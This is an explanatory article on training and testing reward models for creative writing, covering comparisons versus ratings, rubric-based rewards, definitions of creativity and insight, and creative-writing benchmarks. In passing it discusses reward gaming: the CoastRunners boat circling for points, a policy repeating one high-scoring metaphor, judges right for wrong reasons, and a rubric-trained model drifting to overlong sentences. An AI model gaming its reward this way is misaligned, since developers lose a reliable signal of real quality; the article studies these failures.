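Reward models trained on choices alone did worst. When training also took account of how strongly people preferred the winner, choices did about as well as ratings, and the two together did best. The test consists of comparisons, which if anything should favour a model trained on comparisons. These results therefore give little support to the idea that comparison produces a better reward model than rating, at least for ordinary chatbot requests.

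That qualification matters for creative goals. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, including mathematics and code, where the better response is often the one that avoids a definite error. A five-point helpfulness scale works well if annotators know what a fully helpful answer looks like. It's harder to say what a 5 for insight would mean, and annotators might well disagree more about it, though the NVIDIA experiment didn't test this.

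The choices in this experiment also looked consistent only after heavy filtering. Three to five people judged most pairs, and their raw agreement was only 0.49 on a measure that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more. The researchers kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, removed the 10% of pairs on which even those were far apart, and also removed the 22% with no clear overall preference. Agreement rose to 0.88, higher than the 0.79 for helpfulness ratings, but after that much filtering the difference is weak evidence of which task people find easier.

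### What a bare choice leaves out

A choice doesn't show how much better the winner was, and most pairs get too few judgements for the size of the majority to show it. Asking people how strongly they prefer the winner recovers some of this information. In the NVIDIA experiment, pairs with a much better response counted three times as much in the loss as pairs with a slightly better one, which raised the score from 91.5 to 92.7. Meta's method for Llama 2 instead requires a larger gap between the two responses' scores when the preference is stronger. It gave no improvement over plain choices when training started from the ordinary language model.

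A choice also doesn't show whether either output was good. The reward model trained on ratings gave scores between about 0 and 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful, so a developer could discard every training example that scored below 3. The best model trained on choices gave scores between −33.5 and 2.65, which have no such cut-off. This matters less in reinforcement learning than in deciding whether a story is good enough to publish.

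A comparison also doesn't record why the annotator made the choice. In the same experiment, adding annotators' explanations didn't help. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write a human-style justification before naming the winner, and it scored 88.1, while a model of the same design that learned to name only the winner scored 90.0. The dataset was small, with under 7,000 training pairs, and the annotators wrote their reasons in free form, so a larger or more structured collection might have done better.

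In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons given by generative reward models with human annotators' explanations. These models are usually rewarded in training just for naming the right winner, and with only two options, they can easily be right for a bad reason. In one example, a model correctly preferred an answer about the French Revolution for its structure and called both answers factually correct, but the human annotator had rejected the other answer for its historical errors. Reasons didn't match the human ones in 26% of correct choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% by a smaller model trained as a judge, though some of the mismatched reasons may have been sound. On mathematics problems, models hardly ever reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

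The researchers then gave a judge extra reward if the main points of its critique matched those in a human's critique. Both models trained this way chose the right winner more often than models rewarded only for the verdict. So the human reasons contain useful information, although imitating them hadn't been a good way to extract it. They are also expensive to collect, and few preference datasets include them.

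### Rewards from written criteria

People can write a list of what a good answer should contain, called a rubric, in advance instead of explaining each choice afterwards. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics as the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. For each question, a stronger language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

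To compute a reward, an LLM judge decides whether the response meets each criterion. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is a weight. The researchers set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. For example, a question about chest pain might have one criterion of each kind. A response earns 1.0 for telling the patient to seek emergency care (essential), 0.3 for mentioning a useful test (optional) and 0.9 for avoiding false reassurance (pitfall). If it doesn't list the likely causes (important), its total is 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. A unit test is the special case with a single criterion.

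In a second version, the judge reads all the criteria and gives the response one overall score from 1 to 10. This worked better than the weighted sum, which the researchers found hard to tune. So even with the criteria written down, it helped to let the judge decide how to weigh them.

The main baseline was an LLM judge that scored each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method achieved relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with physicians' rubrics, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Scale AI, where the researchers worked, separately reports that the score on a subset of HealthBench rose from 0.249 to 0.319, a relative gain of 28%. The rubric method's advantage was much smaller against a judge that could see the reference answer.

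A separate experiment, with training questions taken from HealthBench itself, shows where the gains came from:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall score from a judge | 23.9% |
| Overall score from a judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
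| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Criteria helped with or without a reference answer, and reference answers helped too. HealthBench grades responses with rubrics, though, so it may favour a model that learned from rubrics. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence in that respect, but it was smaller.

Gunjal and colleagues showed that criteria beat unguided scores, but they didn't compare criteria with a reward model trained on preference pairs. They also chose fields where experts can list much of what a good answer needs. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, did worse than rubrics written for each question. General criteria for an original story, such as "has a surprising ending", are easy to write but would probably also do worse than specific ones. Specific criteria would have to describe the story before anyone had written it.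 If a model derived them from an existing story, they would reward resemblance to that story.

### Criteria inferred from choices

People who can't state their criteria may still reveal them by choosing, and several projects in 2026 tried to turn preference pairs into rubrics. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) describes a way to do this for images. For each pair that people have judged, a model proposes five rubrics that might explain the choice. The method then keeps only the rubrics that lead a judge to consistently pick the same winner as people did.

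*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training two models, one that writes a rubric for the prompt and one that uses the rubric to choose between responses. Both learn from whether the final choice matches the human's. Nobody has to define a good rubric, because a rubric counts as good if it leads to the choice the human made.

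This training matters because, without it, a model's own rubrics can make its judgements worse. *C2* (2026) reports that self-written rubrics lowered the accuracy of a reward model that reasoned before choosing. The project used about 5,000 human-readable comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter model on both helpful and misleading rubrics. That model averaged 78.5% on preference tests, matching a similar model that received its rubrics from a model four times larger. *RubricBench* (2026) tested pairs chosen because the worse response looks attractive, and reports that even the strongest models wrote considerably worse rubrics than human experts did.

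Good rubrics can still improve on a single score. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that, on four benchmarks, judgements based on rubrics matched human preferences better than strong scalar reward models did. The system still used comparison, with a judge that applied the criteria to two responses together, in both orders, and recorded a preference only if the two verdicts agreed. Written criteria made the judgements easier to inspect, but the researchers still used a set of preferences to check and tune the general principles behind the rubrics.

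### Expert writing at Meta

Criteria can go wrong in a consistent direction, and a project at Meta found a case of this. Meta published its first results in September 2026 and a full report in October. Earlier work had suggested that AI judges favour AI prose. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) reports that language models preferred their own writing to that of Nobel Prize winners.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) removed one section, such as the abstract or introduction, from each of a set of published computer science papers. A model read the rest of the paper and wrote a replacement of about the same length. An LLM judge then compared the replacement with the original, in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as writer and judge. The judges preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the combination of writer and judge.

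Written criteria made this worse. When the judge used rubrics GPT-5.6 had generated for each section, the AI version won every time. The initial rubrics in a related experiment suggest why. They were long lists of the claims, methods and results a section should mention, so a section that packed in the whole paper matched more items. The human authors lost points for things they had left out on purpose.

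The researchers' solution was to assume that the expert's section was better and look for criteria that would score it higher. Each expert section and its AI replacement then formed a preference pair, without anyone having to pick the winner. A model wrote rubrics according to a set of instructions, and a judge used the rubrics to score both texts. Another model read the instructions, the scores and the cases where the AI version had won, then revised the instructions to widen the gap in the expert's favour. It was told to base the revisions on real quality and not on superficial signs of human authorship.

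They ran seven rounds of this on 52 sections from 13 papers, five of which they kept for testing. On those five, the human text's average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0, and the AI text's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The revised rubrics put less weight on coverage and rewarded sections that served their own purpose, included only carefully chosen details and left the rest of the paper to other sections.

A rubric that separates human from AI text might detect authorship rather than quality. Li and colleagues checked this by applying the rubrics to papers of low, medium and high writing quality. The human advantage over GPT-5.6 was 0.37 points for the weakest papers, 0.95 for the middle group and 1.39 for the best, which is consistent with the rubrics measuring quality at least in part.

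They then trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with the rubrics as its reward. On a scale where the human text scores 10, the model rose from 8.1 to 9.6 on paper sections and from 2.8 to 8.2 on continuing a story, ahead of every commercial model they tested. On Wikipedia sections it rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The researchers attribute the small gain partly to a weak judge during training. A different model did the final scoring, but with the same kind of rubric used in training.

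These gains are based on only 38 human judgements. The researchers themselves compared the trained model's writing with that of the untrained Qwen model, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's writing 16 times to 2 on paper sections, which came from their own papers, and 19 times to 1 on stories. Both tests show an improvement over a fairly weak starting point, but they don't show that the model writes as well as an expert. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that Jason Weston, one of the researchers, nevertheless announced that they had "solved the AI slop problem".

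The rubric scores also didn't reflect some changes in the stories. After training, the average sentence was 27 words long, compared with 17 in the human stories and 13 in the model's stories before training. A reader would surely notice sentences that long. The researchers then added a simple program to the reward that measured features such as sentence and paragraph length. This brought the average down to 20 words, but the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

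### Choosing the judges, the question and the pairs

Comparisons let a developer train a model for insight or originality without defining either, but the developer still has to decide whom to ask. Li and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on the choices of non-experts can't judge writing better than those people can. They instead treated published authors and prizewinning novelists as the standard, which leaves part of that decision to journal reviewers and prize committees. Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Expert Preference-based Evaluation of Automated Related Work Generation*, likewise hold that judging scientific writing requires knowing the field's criteria and being able to discern what its experts prefer.

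The judge's choice also depends on how the question is worded. A judge who sees a polished but familiar story beside a strange and uneven one might choose the first as better and the second as more original. If the question is just which story is better, the judge decides how much originality counts, and the developer never finds out how much. NVIDIA's annotators had rated helpfulness just before choosing, so they probably had helpfulness in mind.

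Meta's pairs always match a human text with a model's, so they contain no direct evidence about which of two human stories is more original. Filtering pairs can also change the goal. *HelpSteer2-Preference* leaves out pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference. This is sensible if disagreement mostly comes from carelessness, but with fiction it may come from a story that some readers love and others can't stand. Filtering would then leave fewer such stories in the reward model's training data.

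## What do creativity, originality and insight mean, and can they be measured?

If a developer asks which of two stories is more creative without defining the word, judges will use their own definitions, which may differ. Psychologists mostly agree on a definition of creativity. Originality, which is part of creativity, is easy to define but hard to observe. Insight has no agreed definition.

### Originality and usefulness

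In 2012, Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out what psychologists call the standard definition of creativity, which requires both originality and effectiveness. Effectiveness can mean usefulness, value or fit to the task, so a joke is effective if it is funny. Slides by the psychologist Dean Simonton (2021) give an example that fails each requirement. A bank safe made of soap bubbles is original but useless, and a reinvented wheel is useful but unoriginal.

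A reward has to be one number, so a developer who scores the two parts separately must combine them. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, reject adding them, because a useless work could then make up for its uselessness by being very original. Multiplying prevents this, since a zero on either part gives zero overall, but it also drags down ordinary work. Something that scores 0.5 out of 1 on both parts gets only 0.25. They propose a weighted geometric mean instead:

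C = O^w × U^(1 − w)

O is originality, U is usefulness, and w is the weight on originality. When w is 0.5, a work that scores 0.5 on both originality and usefulness gets 0.5 overall, and a work that scores zero on either still gets zero.

The choice of weight can change which work scores higher. Suppose a conventional story scores 0.2 for originality and 0.9 for usefulness, and a strange one scores 0.8 and 0.4. With equal weights, the strange story scores 0.57 overall and the conventional one 0.42. If originality's weight, w, is 0.3, which Kim and Runco suggest might suit an East Asian setting, the conventional story scores 0.57 and the strange one 0.49.

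The formula can include other factors, such as surprise or the maker's intention. Kim and Runco give purely AI-generated work a zero for intention, which makes its creativity zero however good the text is. That version can't serve as a reward, because every output would get the same score.

### New to whom?

The textbook *Thinking and Intelligence* describes an original idea as an improbable one, which few people would have and often nobody else has had. The philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea P-creative (for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative if it is new in history.

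The mathematician Timothy Gowers had an idea of the first kind when he was about 11. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences, and so on, until every number in the row was the same. For cubes that number is 6, and he found by experiment that for nth powers it is n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Mathematicians had long known this, but Gowers (2026) recalls in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that he later understood the topic much better because he had discovered it himself.

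That sort of originality is worth rewarding in a student. But a reader who asks a language model for an original story presumably wants something new in history, or at least new to readers. A judge can only report whether the story is new to them, and it may already be familiar to other readers.

Boden's definition also requires a creative idea to be surprising, as well as new and valuable. Simonton (2015) argues that "novelty" conflates originality and surprise. In the later slides, Simonton gives each idea a probability p of occurring to someone at the start, and a value v for how well that person already knows that it will be useful. Originality is 1 − p and surprise is 1 − v. If a cook seldom thinks of a recipe but knows that it always works, the recipe is fairly original but not at all surprising.

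### Agreement among judges

*Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity* notes that the definition doesn't address what role a subjective judge might play. The psychologist Teresa Amabile's consensual assessment technique relies entirely on judges, and treats a work as creative to the extent that qualified judges independently agree it is. According to Kim and Runco, the judges don't confer, and the researcher doesn't train them. They usually rate a set of works made for the same task, relative to one another.

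This suits reward modelling because it turns a question about meaning into data that people can collect. But the result depends on who is on the panel. Poets might agree with each other about a set of slogans but disagree with a panel of advertising copywriters, who also agree among themselves, and the technique offers no way to tell which panel is right. It therefore matters a great deal who counts as "qualified", which for originality largely means well read.

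### What a judge of insight could look for

Psychologists mostly use "insight" for what happens when someone tries the obvious approaches to a problem, gets stuck, and then sees it in a different way that makes the solution easy. In a standard example, two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the problem is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. People can try arrangements for hours. But every domino covers one black square and one white one, and the missing corners are the same colour, so no arrangement can cover the 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other that remain.

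A judge using this definition would look for a new description of the problem that makes the answer follow in a few steps. But the insight happens in someone's mind, and the judge sees only a text. Someone who already knows the chessboard puzzle won't be surprised by the solution.

Another tradition connects insight with understanding. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, suggests giving academic credit for what he calls a motivated explanation, which answers the question "how would you think of that?" A proof puts definitions at the start, and every statement in it must be correct. A motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has met the problem it solves, and may begin with a natural but wrong idea and repair it. It should also make clear why the theorem was worth stating.

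Here the judge would ask, for each new idea in the text, whether it is clear where the idea came from. Sanderson thinks the answers are close enough to yes or no for practical use, but he accepts that nobody will be able to check them the way the programming language Lean checks proofs. "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations", he writes.

Insight can also mean finding the right concept. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem of his own for which the hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding a framework in which to express it. Once he had the right definitions, the theorem was easy to state and straightforward to prove. A judge would look for a new concept that makes other things simpler, including things the author never mentions. Those simplifications may take years to appear, so a judge who has ten minutes to compare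 two texts is mostly guessing.

The same text can do well on one of these definitions and badly on another. A bare statement of the chessboard solution ("colour the squares and count") changes how the reader sees the problem, but it is a poor motivated explanation because it doesn't show why anyone would think of colour. It does well as a concept, because colouring arguments solve many other tiling problems. If a developer asks judges which of two arguments is "more insightful", they will probably apply a mixture of all three definitions, and sometimes vote for the better prose.

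### Proofs without understanding

Mathematics recently provided an example of a measure that no longer matched its goal. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, published a declaration about AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. According to *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026), AI had solved one of the biggest open problems a week earlier. The declaration, which Tao (2026) posted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight.

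Their argument depends on how mathematicians used to solve famous problems. They almost always found new ideas along the way, which others then studied, simplified and taught, until some reached textbooks. A solution was therefore good evidence that understanding had grown or soon would. AI systems can now produce solutions faster than mathematicians can understand them, often without a proper account of the method or the earlier work behind it. The proofs are correct, but a correct proof is no longer good evidence that anyone understands more.

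Collas (2026) quotes William Thurston, a Fields medallist, who wrote in 1994 that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. Brune and van Erven make much the same argument in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (draft of 27 November 2026). They expect digesting and explaining results to become central now that proofs are plentiful.

The declaration had over 7,000 signatures within a week, but not everyone accepts its account of the goal. Gowers, also a Fields medallist, declined to sign. He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems to gain understanding to those who seek understanding so they can solve problems. He didn't want to tell the second group, which includes him, that its temperament is wrong. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), agrees that the value of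 mathematics lies in understanding. But he argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, for example when computers began to assist with proofs. He expects mathematicians to work out together what AI-made proofs mean.

In CoastRunners, where a boat circled for points, the score was a poor measure of racing from the start. Proofs, however, were a good measure of insight for centuries. They became less reliable when machines began to produce them, even though a program can now check them almost perfectly. A measure of creativity that works well on human writing could fail for the same reason once a model trains against it.

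### Tests and automatic measures

The oldest measures are tests of divergent thinking, the ability to think of many different answers to an open question. In the Alternative Uses Task, which J. P. Guilford described in 1967, people list uses for an ordinary object such as a bowl. The Torrance tests, from the same decade, score answers for fluency (how many there are), flexibility (how many kinds), originality and elaboration. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) describes a current rubric that also scores whether the ideas are feasible and address the problem, so it covers usefulness as well.

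These tests transfer badly to language models. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, point out that fluency means little when a model can list ideas almost without limit. The tests also score a person or model, while a reward model has to score a single text. And thinking of many uses for a bowl is quite different from writing a good story.

Other measures assess the text itself. Lu and colleagues compared several of them in three areas, using two sets of texts in each, one of which was supposed to be more creative. For stories, the sets were 150 plots by people and 150 by language models. For problem solving, they were unconventional and conventional uses of household objects. For research, they were 513 papers that a machine-learning conference had accepted and 513 that it had rejected, matched for soundness and presentation.

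The Creativity Index measures how little a text's wording overlaps with a large collection of web text. It calculates the share of the text's words that fall outside any run of at least L words also found in the collection, then averages this share over several values of L. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the words, and is roughly the number of tokens the model is in effect choosing between at each step. Another measure counts texts that use a common sentence pattern, defined by parts of speech. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, also scored the texts using detailed written criteria.

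A smaller test used embeddings on 30 texts from each group. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents meaning, so similar ideas get similar lists. A model picked out the five main concepts in each text, and the score was the average distance between their embeddings.

| Measure | Stories: human / model | Solutions: unconventional / conventional | Papers: accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
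| Creativity Index | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 7.03 / 7.36 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 8.62 / 8.50 |
| Texts with a common sentence pattern (lower is better) | 77.3% / 96.7% | 38.7% / 31.9% | 54.6% / 63.2% |
| LLM judge | 2.69 / 2.02 | 3.02 / 2.60 | 2.84 / 2.85 |
| Distance between concepts | 0.447 / 0.421 | 0.402 / 0.402 | 0.420 / 0.435 |

No measure separated the groups in all three areas. The Creativity Index did very well on stories but was uninformative for solutions and papers, where a new idea can be expressed in ordinary words. Even on stories, the result depended on the settings. With one reference collection, the gap between human and model plots was 0.22 when L was 5 and 0.09 when the researchers averaged over values from 5 to 11. They also left well-known films out of the human plots, which probably raised the human score.

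Perplexity comes closest to the textbook idea of originality as low probability, but it barely distinguished the groups. It measures the probability of the words, so a familiar thought in odd phrasing scores higher than a startling thought in plain English.

Counting sentence patterns showed that the language models often marked a plot twist by writing that someone's life "takes a turn when" something happens. These counts are useful evidence about style, but unconventional solutions used common patterns more often than conventional solutions did.

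The embedding measure compares a text only with itself, so a story about a violin, a tax return and a volcano would score well even if a hundred such stories existed. Kim and Runco describe another use of embeddings, in which software maps thousands of existing works by similarity and scores a new one by its distance from them. This is closer to measuring originality, although nonsense would also score well.

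The LLM judge was better at ranking plots than at classifying them as creative or not. Lu and colleagues counted a plot as creative if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only 3 of the 150 human plots and none of the models' plots passed, so the accuracy was 51%. But much of this failure comes from the cut-off, and a reward model needs only the order of the plots. If scores follow a bell curve, the averages and spreads in the table's source data imply that a random human plot would outscore a random model plot about 76% of the time. On papers, the same calculation gives 50%, which is no better than chance, and the judge's scores for contribution correlated at only 0.16 with those of the conference's reviewers.

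The judge also contradicted itself in about 20% of cases when the question was changed from whether a solution was "conventional" to whether it was "unconventional". A judge that assessed the same text three times was consistent only 40% of the time. Current models are much stronger, so these problems are probably less severe today.

The groups are rough stand-ins for creativity. Some human plots are dull, and conferences reject some original papers. People who were shown 30 random pairs from each area picked the text labelled "creative" 73% of the time, so a perfect measure of what they meant by creativity would have differed from the labels fairly often.

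### CrEval and CREward

Two projects trained models to judge creativity by comparison. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Text Creativity Across Diverse Domains*, first tested how context affects agreement between human judges. Three people who compared 400 pairs of texts without context reached an agreement of 0.59, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.75 when the two texts answered the same prompt. For example, "Your neighbor's alarm" is a good joke as an answer to a prompt about what wakes people up besides an alarm, but it means almost nothing without the prompt.

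For the test set, 30 people rated responses for creativity from 1 to 4, and the researchers averaged the ratings. If the averages for two responses to a prompt differed by more than 0.3, the higher-rated response won the pair. If they differed by less than 0.1, the pair was a tie. The averages were very reliable (0.92), but if all 30 people rated every response, this implies a reliability of only about 0.28 for one person's rating. A single judgement of creativity is therefore mostly noise or mostly personal taste, and we can't tell which from the averages.

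Cao and colleagues couldn't afford human labels for their training set of over a million responses. Instead, they assumed that a stronger model writes more creative responses than a weaker one, and that a model writes more creatively when asked to. Human checks supported the first assumption in 86.6% of pairs and the second in 81.4%. They also used poems, jokes and other human writing as the most creative examples, and responses to unrelated prompts as the least creative. Including the unrelated responses trains the judge to favour responses that fit their prompt, which is the usefulness half of the standard definition of creativity.

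The larger version of the resulting judge, CrEval, has 14 billion parameters and agreed with the human labels on 76% of pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on 74%, GPT-4o on 64%, the Creativity Index on 57% and perplexity on 43%. Chance is below 50% here because ties count as a third answer. A smaller CrEval scored 74.5% with all the data, 63% without the model-written responses and 59% without the human-written ones, so the human writing contributed more.

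The researchers then trained a model with DPO, using human texts as the preferred responses and CrEval to choose the rejected ones. People preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4o-mini's 59% of the time, compared with 52% when the rejected responses were chosen at random from the models' answers and 36% when the model had only imitated the human texts. So CrEval captures something that people recognise as creativity, at least in short and mostly Chinese texts. It is harder to say how much of this is originality, because many of CrEval's training labels record which model wrote a response, and a stronger model's answer may win for being clearer or better informed.

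*CREward* (Han, Mahdavi-Amiri and colleagues, 2025) divides the creativity of an image into geometry (shape), material and texture. Five people with design training compared pictures of chairs, cars, handbags, bowls and vases. For each pair, they chose the more creative image in each of these respects and overall, or called a tie. Each kind of object had 25 images, and each image appeared in eight pairs.

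The overall creativity ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the ranking for geometry, compared with 0.65 for material and 0.58 for texture. A developer who trained a reward model on overall creativity would therefore mostly be rewarding unusual shapes. The judges also agreed more about geometry than about texture, with average correlations between their rankings of 0.71 and 0.46. Separate scores let a developer choose which type of creativity to encourage and see where the judges agree less.

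The CREward model has an output for each type and one for overall creativity, and learns from pairs with a Bradley–Terry loss. Another AI model, Gemma 3, labelled its 5,000 training pairs. CREward still agreed with the designers on 72% to 77% of pairs, depending on the type. Text is less obviously divided into parts, but the results on stories and research papers suggest at least separating new wording from new ideas.

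### What two texts can't show

Raters can often judge usefulness from the prompt and the text. Originality is harder to judge, even when the question is split, because it depends on how the text relates to everything that came before it, and most of that is missing from the comparison.

However carefully a judge reads two stories, they can't tell from the texts alone whether a plot is original, because that depends on what was published earlier. Suppose story A's plot is new. If someone had published the same plot in an obscure magazine in 1931, A would not be original, but the judge would still see the same two texts. Any rule that uses only those texts must therefore give the same answer in both cases.

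The label depends on what the judge has read as well as on the stories. A judge who knows the magazine will mark A down, and one who doesn't will praise it. A reward model starts as a language model and may have seen the 1931 story in training, but that won't necessarily help. If the judges keep rewarding borrowed plots that they don't recognise, the reward model learns to predict those choices and to ignore any resemblance it could detect.

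Whether a description is original also changes over time. Suppose a policy is asked to describe an old man's failing memory, and one time in a thousand it calls his memory a cloakroom that has lost its tickets. Readers have never seen this metaphor before, and 90% of them prefer it to the usual description. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model learns to score it 2.2 points higher. If all the other descriptions score the same and the KL penalty's β is 0.25, the best policy uses the metaphor 87% of the time, or about a thousand times in 1,150 requests.

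A reader can be right to judge a response original when it first appears. By the thousandth copy it is a cliché, but the reward model still gives it the same score, because the score depends only on the prompt and the text. Training treats a judgement that was correct at one moment as a permanent property of the text.

New comparisons help only if the judges know that other outputs repeat the same material. A judge who sees the cloakroom metaphor for the first time will still choose it, and if both outputs contain it, the judge will decide on other grounds. Judges who have grown tired of the metaphor will vote it down, but the reward model then learns to penalise that metaphor rather than repetition. The policy can switch to another metaphor that scores well and repeat that one. Experiments are needed to show whether real models narrow in this way, but a reward that scores each text alone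 cannot prevent it.

Judging originality requires information from outside the pair. Kim and Runco describe a system for open-ended mathematics exercises that compares each answer with a stored collection and gives it zero for originality if it matches one already there. The collection can be a historical archive or a dated record of a class's answers, so a teacher can decide whether "new" means new to mathematics or new to the class. The system can do this because software can rewrite any two equivalent expressions in the same standard form. Stories have no standard form, so a search for shared wording would find a repeated detail such as the second cloakroom but miss the same plot retold in different words. A developer would also have to add the policy's own output to the collection during training.

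## How well do reward models predict judgements of creative writing?

To test a reward model, researchers show it new pairs of texts and count how often it picks the preferred one. On creative writing, this pairwise accuracy ranges from about 50%, which is chance, to 82%. Much of the spread arises because the tests define "preference" differently, using Reddit votes, annotators' scores, professional edits or the judgements of other language models.

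### Reddit votes

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, people post ideas for stories, others write the stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) turns these votes into preference pairs of stories written for the same prompt, with the higher-voted story labelled as preferred. It has 43,827 training pairs from stories posted before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from later stories.

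Votes also depend on things other than quality. An earlier story has more time to collect them, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the winner appeared after the loser. They required at least 10 votes per story and a clear gap in votes between the two. Winners were still longer than losers in 65% of pairs, so the researchers discarded pairs until length did not predict the winner.

The controls for timing and length both made a measurable difference. Fein and colleagues trained small reward models on less filtered versions of the data, which had at least nine times as many pairs. Without the control for timing, accuracy levelled off at 65%. With the control for timing but not the one for length, accuracy reached 70%, and the model usually picked the longer story.

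With all the controls, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters predicted 78% of the human judgements correctly. A model trained to answer with just the letter of the better story did about as well. The best LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, and the smallest open models reached 58% to 60%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so current judges may do better.

The scalar model was also tested on new stories and new readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model chose the best and worst of each set. Crowd workers preferred its best story 57% of the time and its worst 41% of the time. The margin is small for the two extremes of 64 stories, perhaps because crowd workers have different preferences from Reddit users or because the stories were very similar. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same task.

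### Texts without obvious errors

It's easy to choose between two texts if one has bad grammar or factual errors. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built WritingPreferenceBench to test how well reward models do without such clues. It has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones. Language models wrote all the texts, which range from poems and fan fiction to CVs and meeting minutes. A filter removed the roughly 15% of responses that had serious grammatical or factual errors or clearly ignored the prompt.

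Eleven trained annotators scored the remaining responses from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative and good enough to publish. Two responses became a pair if their scores differed by at least one point and at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better. The labels therefore come from ratings against a written scale rather than direct choices between two texts.

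Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, and fourteen LLM judges averaged 53.9%. The three generative reward models tested averaged 64.6% across the two languages, and their lowest score was 50.3%. The 81.8% that the paper's abstract reports for generative reward models is the best model's score in English.

The scalar average needs care too. One of the four models was built to judge mathematics, and its English scores are identical in every genre to those of a general reward model nearly four times its size, which is almost certainly a copying error. Without the mathematics model and the duplicated row, the average is 54.9%. One scalar model, RM-Mistral-7B, got 62.6% on the English pairs, which is far above chance for 1,200 pairs.

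The researchers also matched length less closely than they suggest. The English winners average 1,450 words and the losers 840, although the medians are closer, at about 960 and 790. A model that just gives longer texts higher scores could do better than chance on these pairs.

Accuracy varies a lot by genre, and Ying and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have learned genre-specific shortcuts. Their most striking example is weak evidence because it involves so few pairs. On Chinese poetry, one scalar model got 2 of 11 pairs right (18.2%) and another got 9 (81.8%). Random guessing would give a result at least that extreme about one time in 15, and with 21 models, eight genres and two languages, the benchmark has many opportunities for such results. The low scores on English scriptwriting are harder to attribute to chance, because 13 of the 14 LLM judges scored below 50% and three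 of them scored 17.4%. That genre seems to have only 23 pairs, but the judges may well share a dislike of something that the annotators enjoyed.

The language matters less on average. The LLM judges averaged 55.5% in English and 52.0% in Chinese, though OpenAI's o4-mini scored 13 points lower in Chinese than in English.

### The best of four stories

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *STORYALIGN*, made a benchmark called StoryRMB, in which a model has to pick the best of four stories written for the same premise. Chance is therefore 25%. There are 1,133 of these items, and people supplied the answers directly for only some of them:

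| Items | The four stories | How the researchers chose the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 509 | One by a person, three by language models | They assumed the human story was best, and annotators confirmed it |
| 394 | All by language models | Four LLM judges scored the stories, and annotators checked the ranking |
| 230 | All by language models | The LLM judges disagreed, so annotators ranked the stories |

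In the middle group, the machine ranking was kept whenever the annotators couldn't decide. A reward model can therefore do well on about a third of the benchmark by agreeing with other language models. In a separate check, a common method of scoring stories with a language model chose the right answer in 94% of the items without a human story, but only 54% of those with one. Xia and colleagues conclude that the method is good at evaluating machine-written stories. The result could equally mean that the labels for those stories mostly reflect which stories language models rate highly.

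GPT-4o did best among existing models, at 66.3%. The best existing scalar reward model got 49.7%, and several scored below 25%. A model can do worse than chance if it consistently rates machine-written stories above human ones, and the existing models did much worse on the items with a human story.

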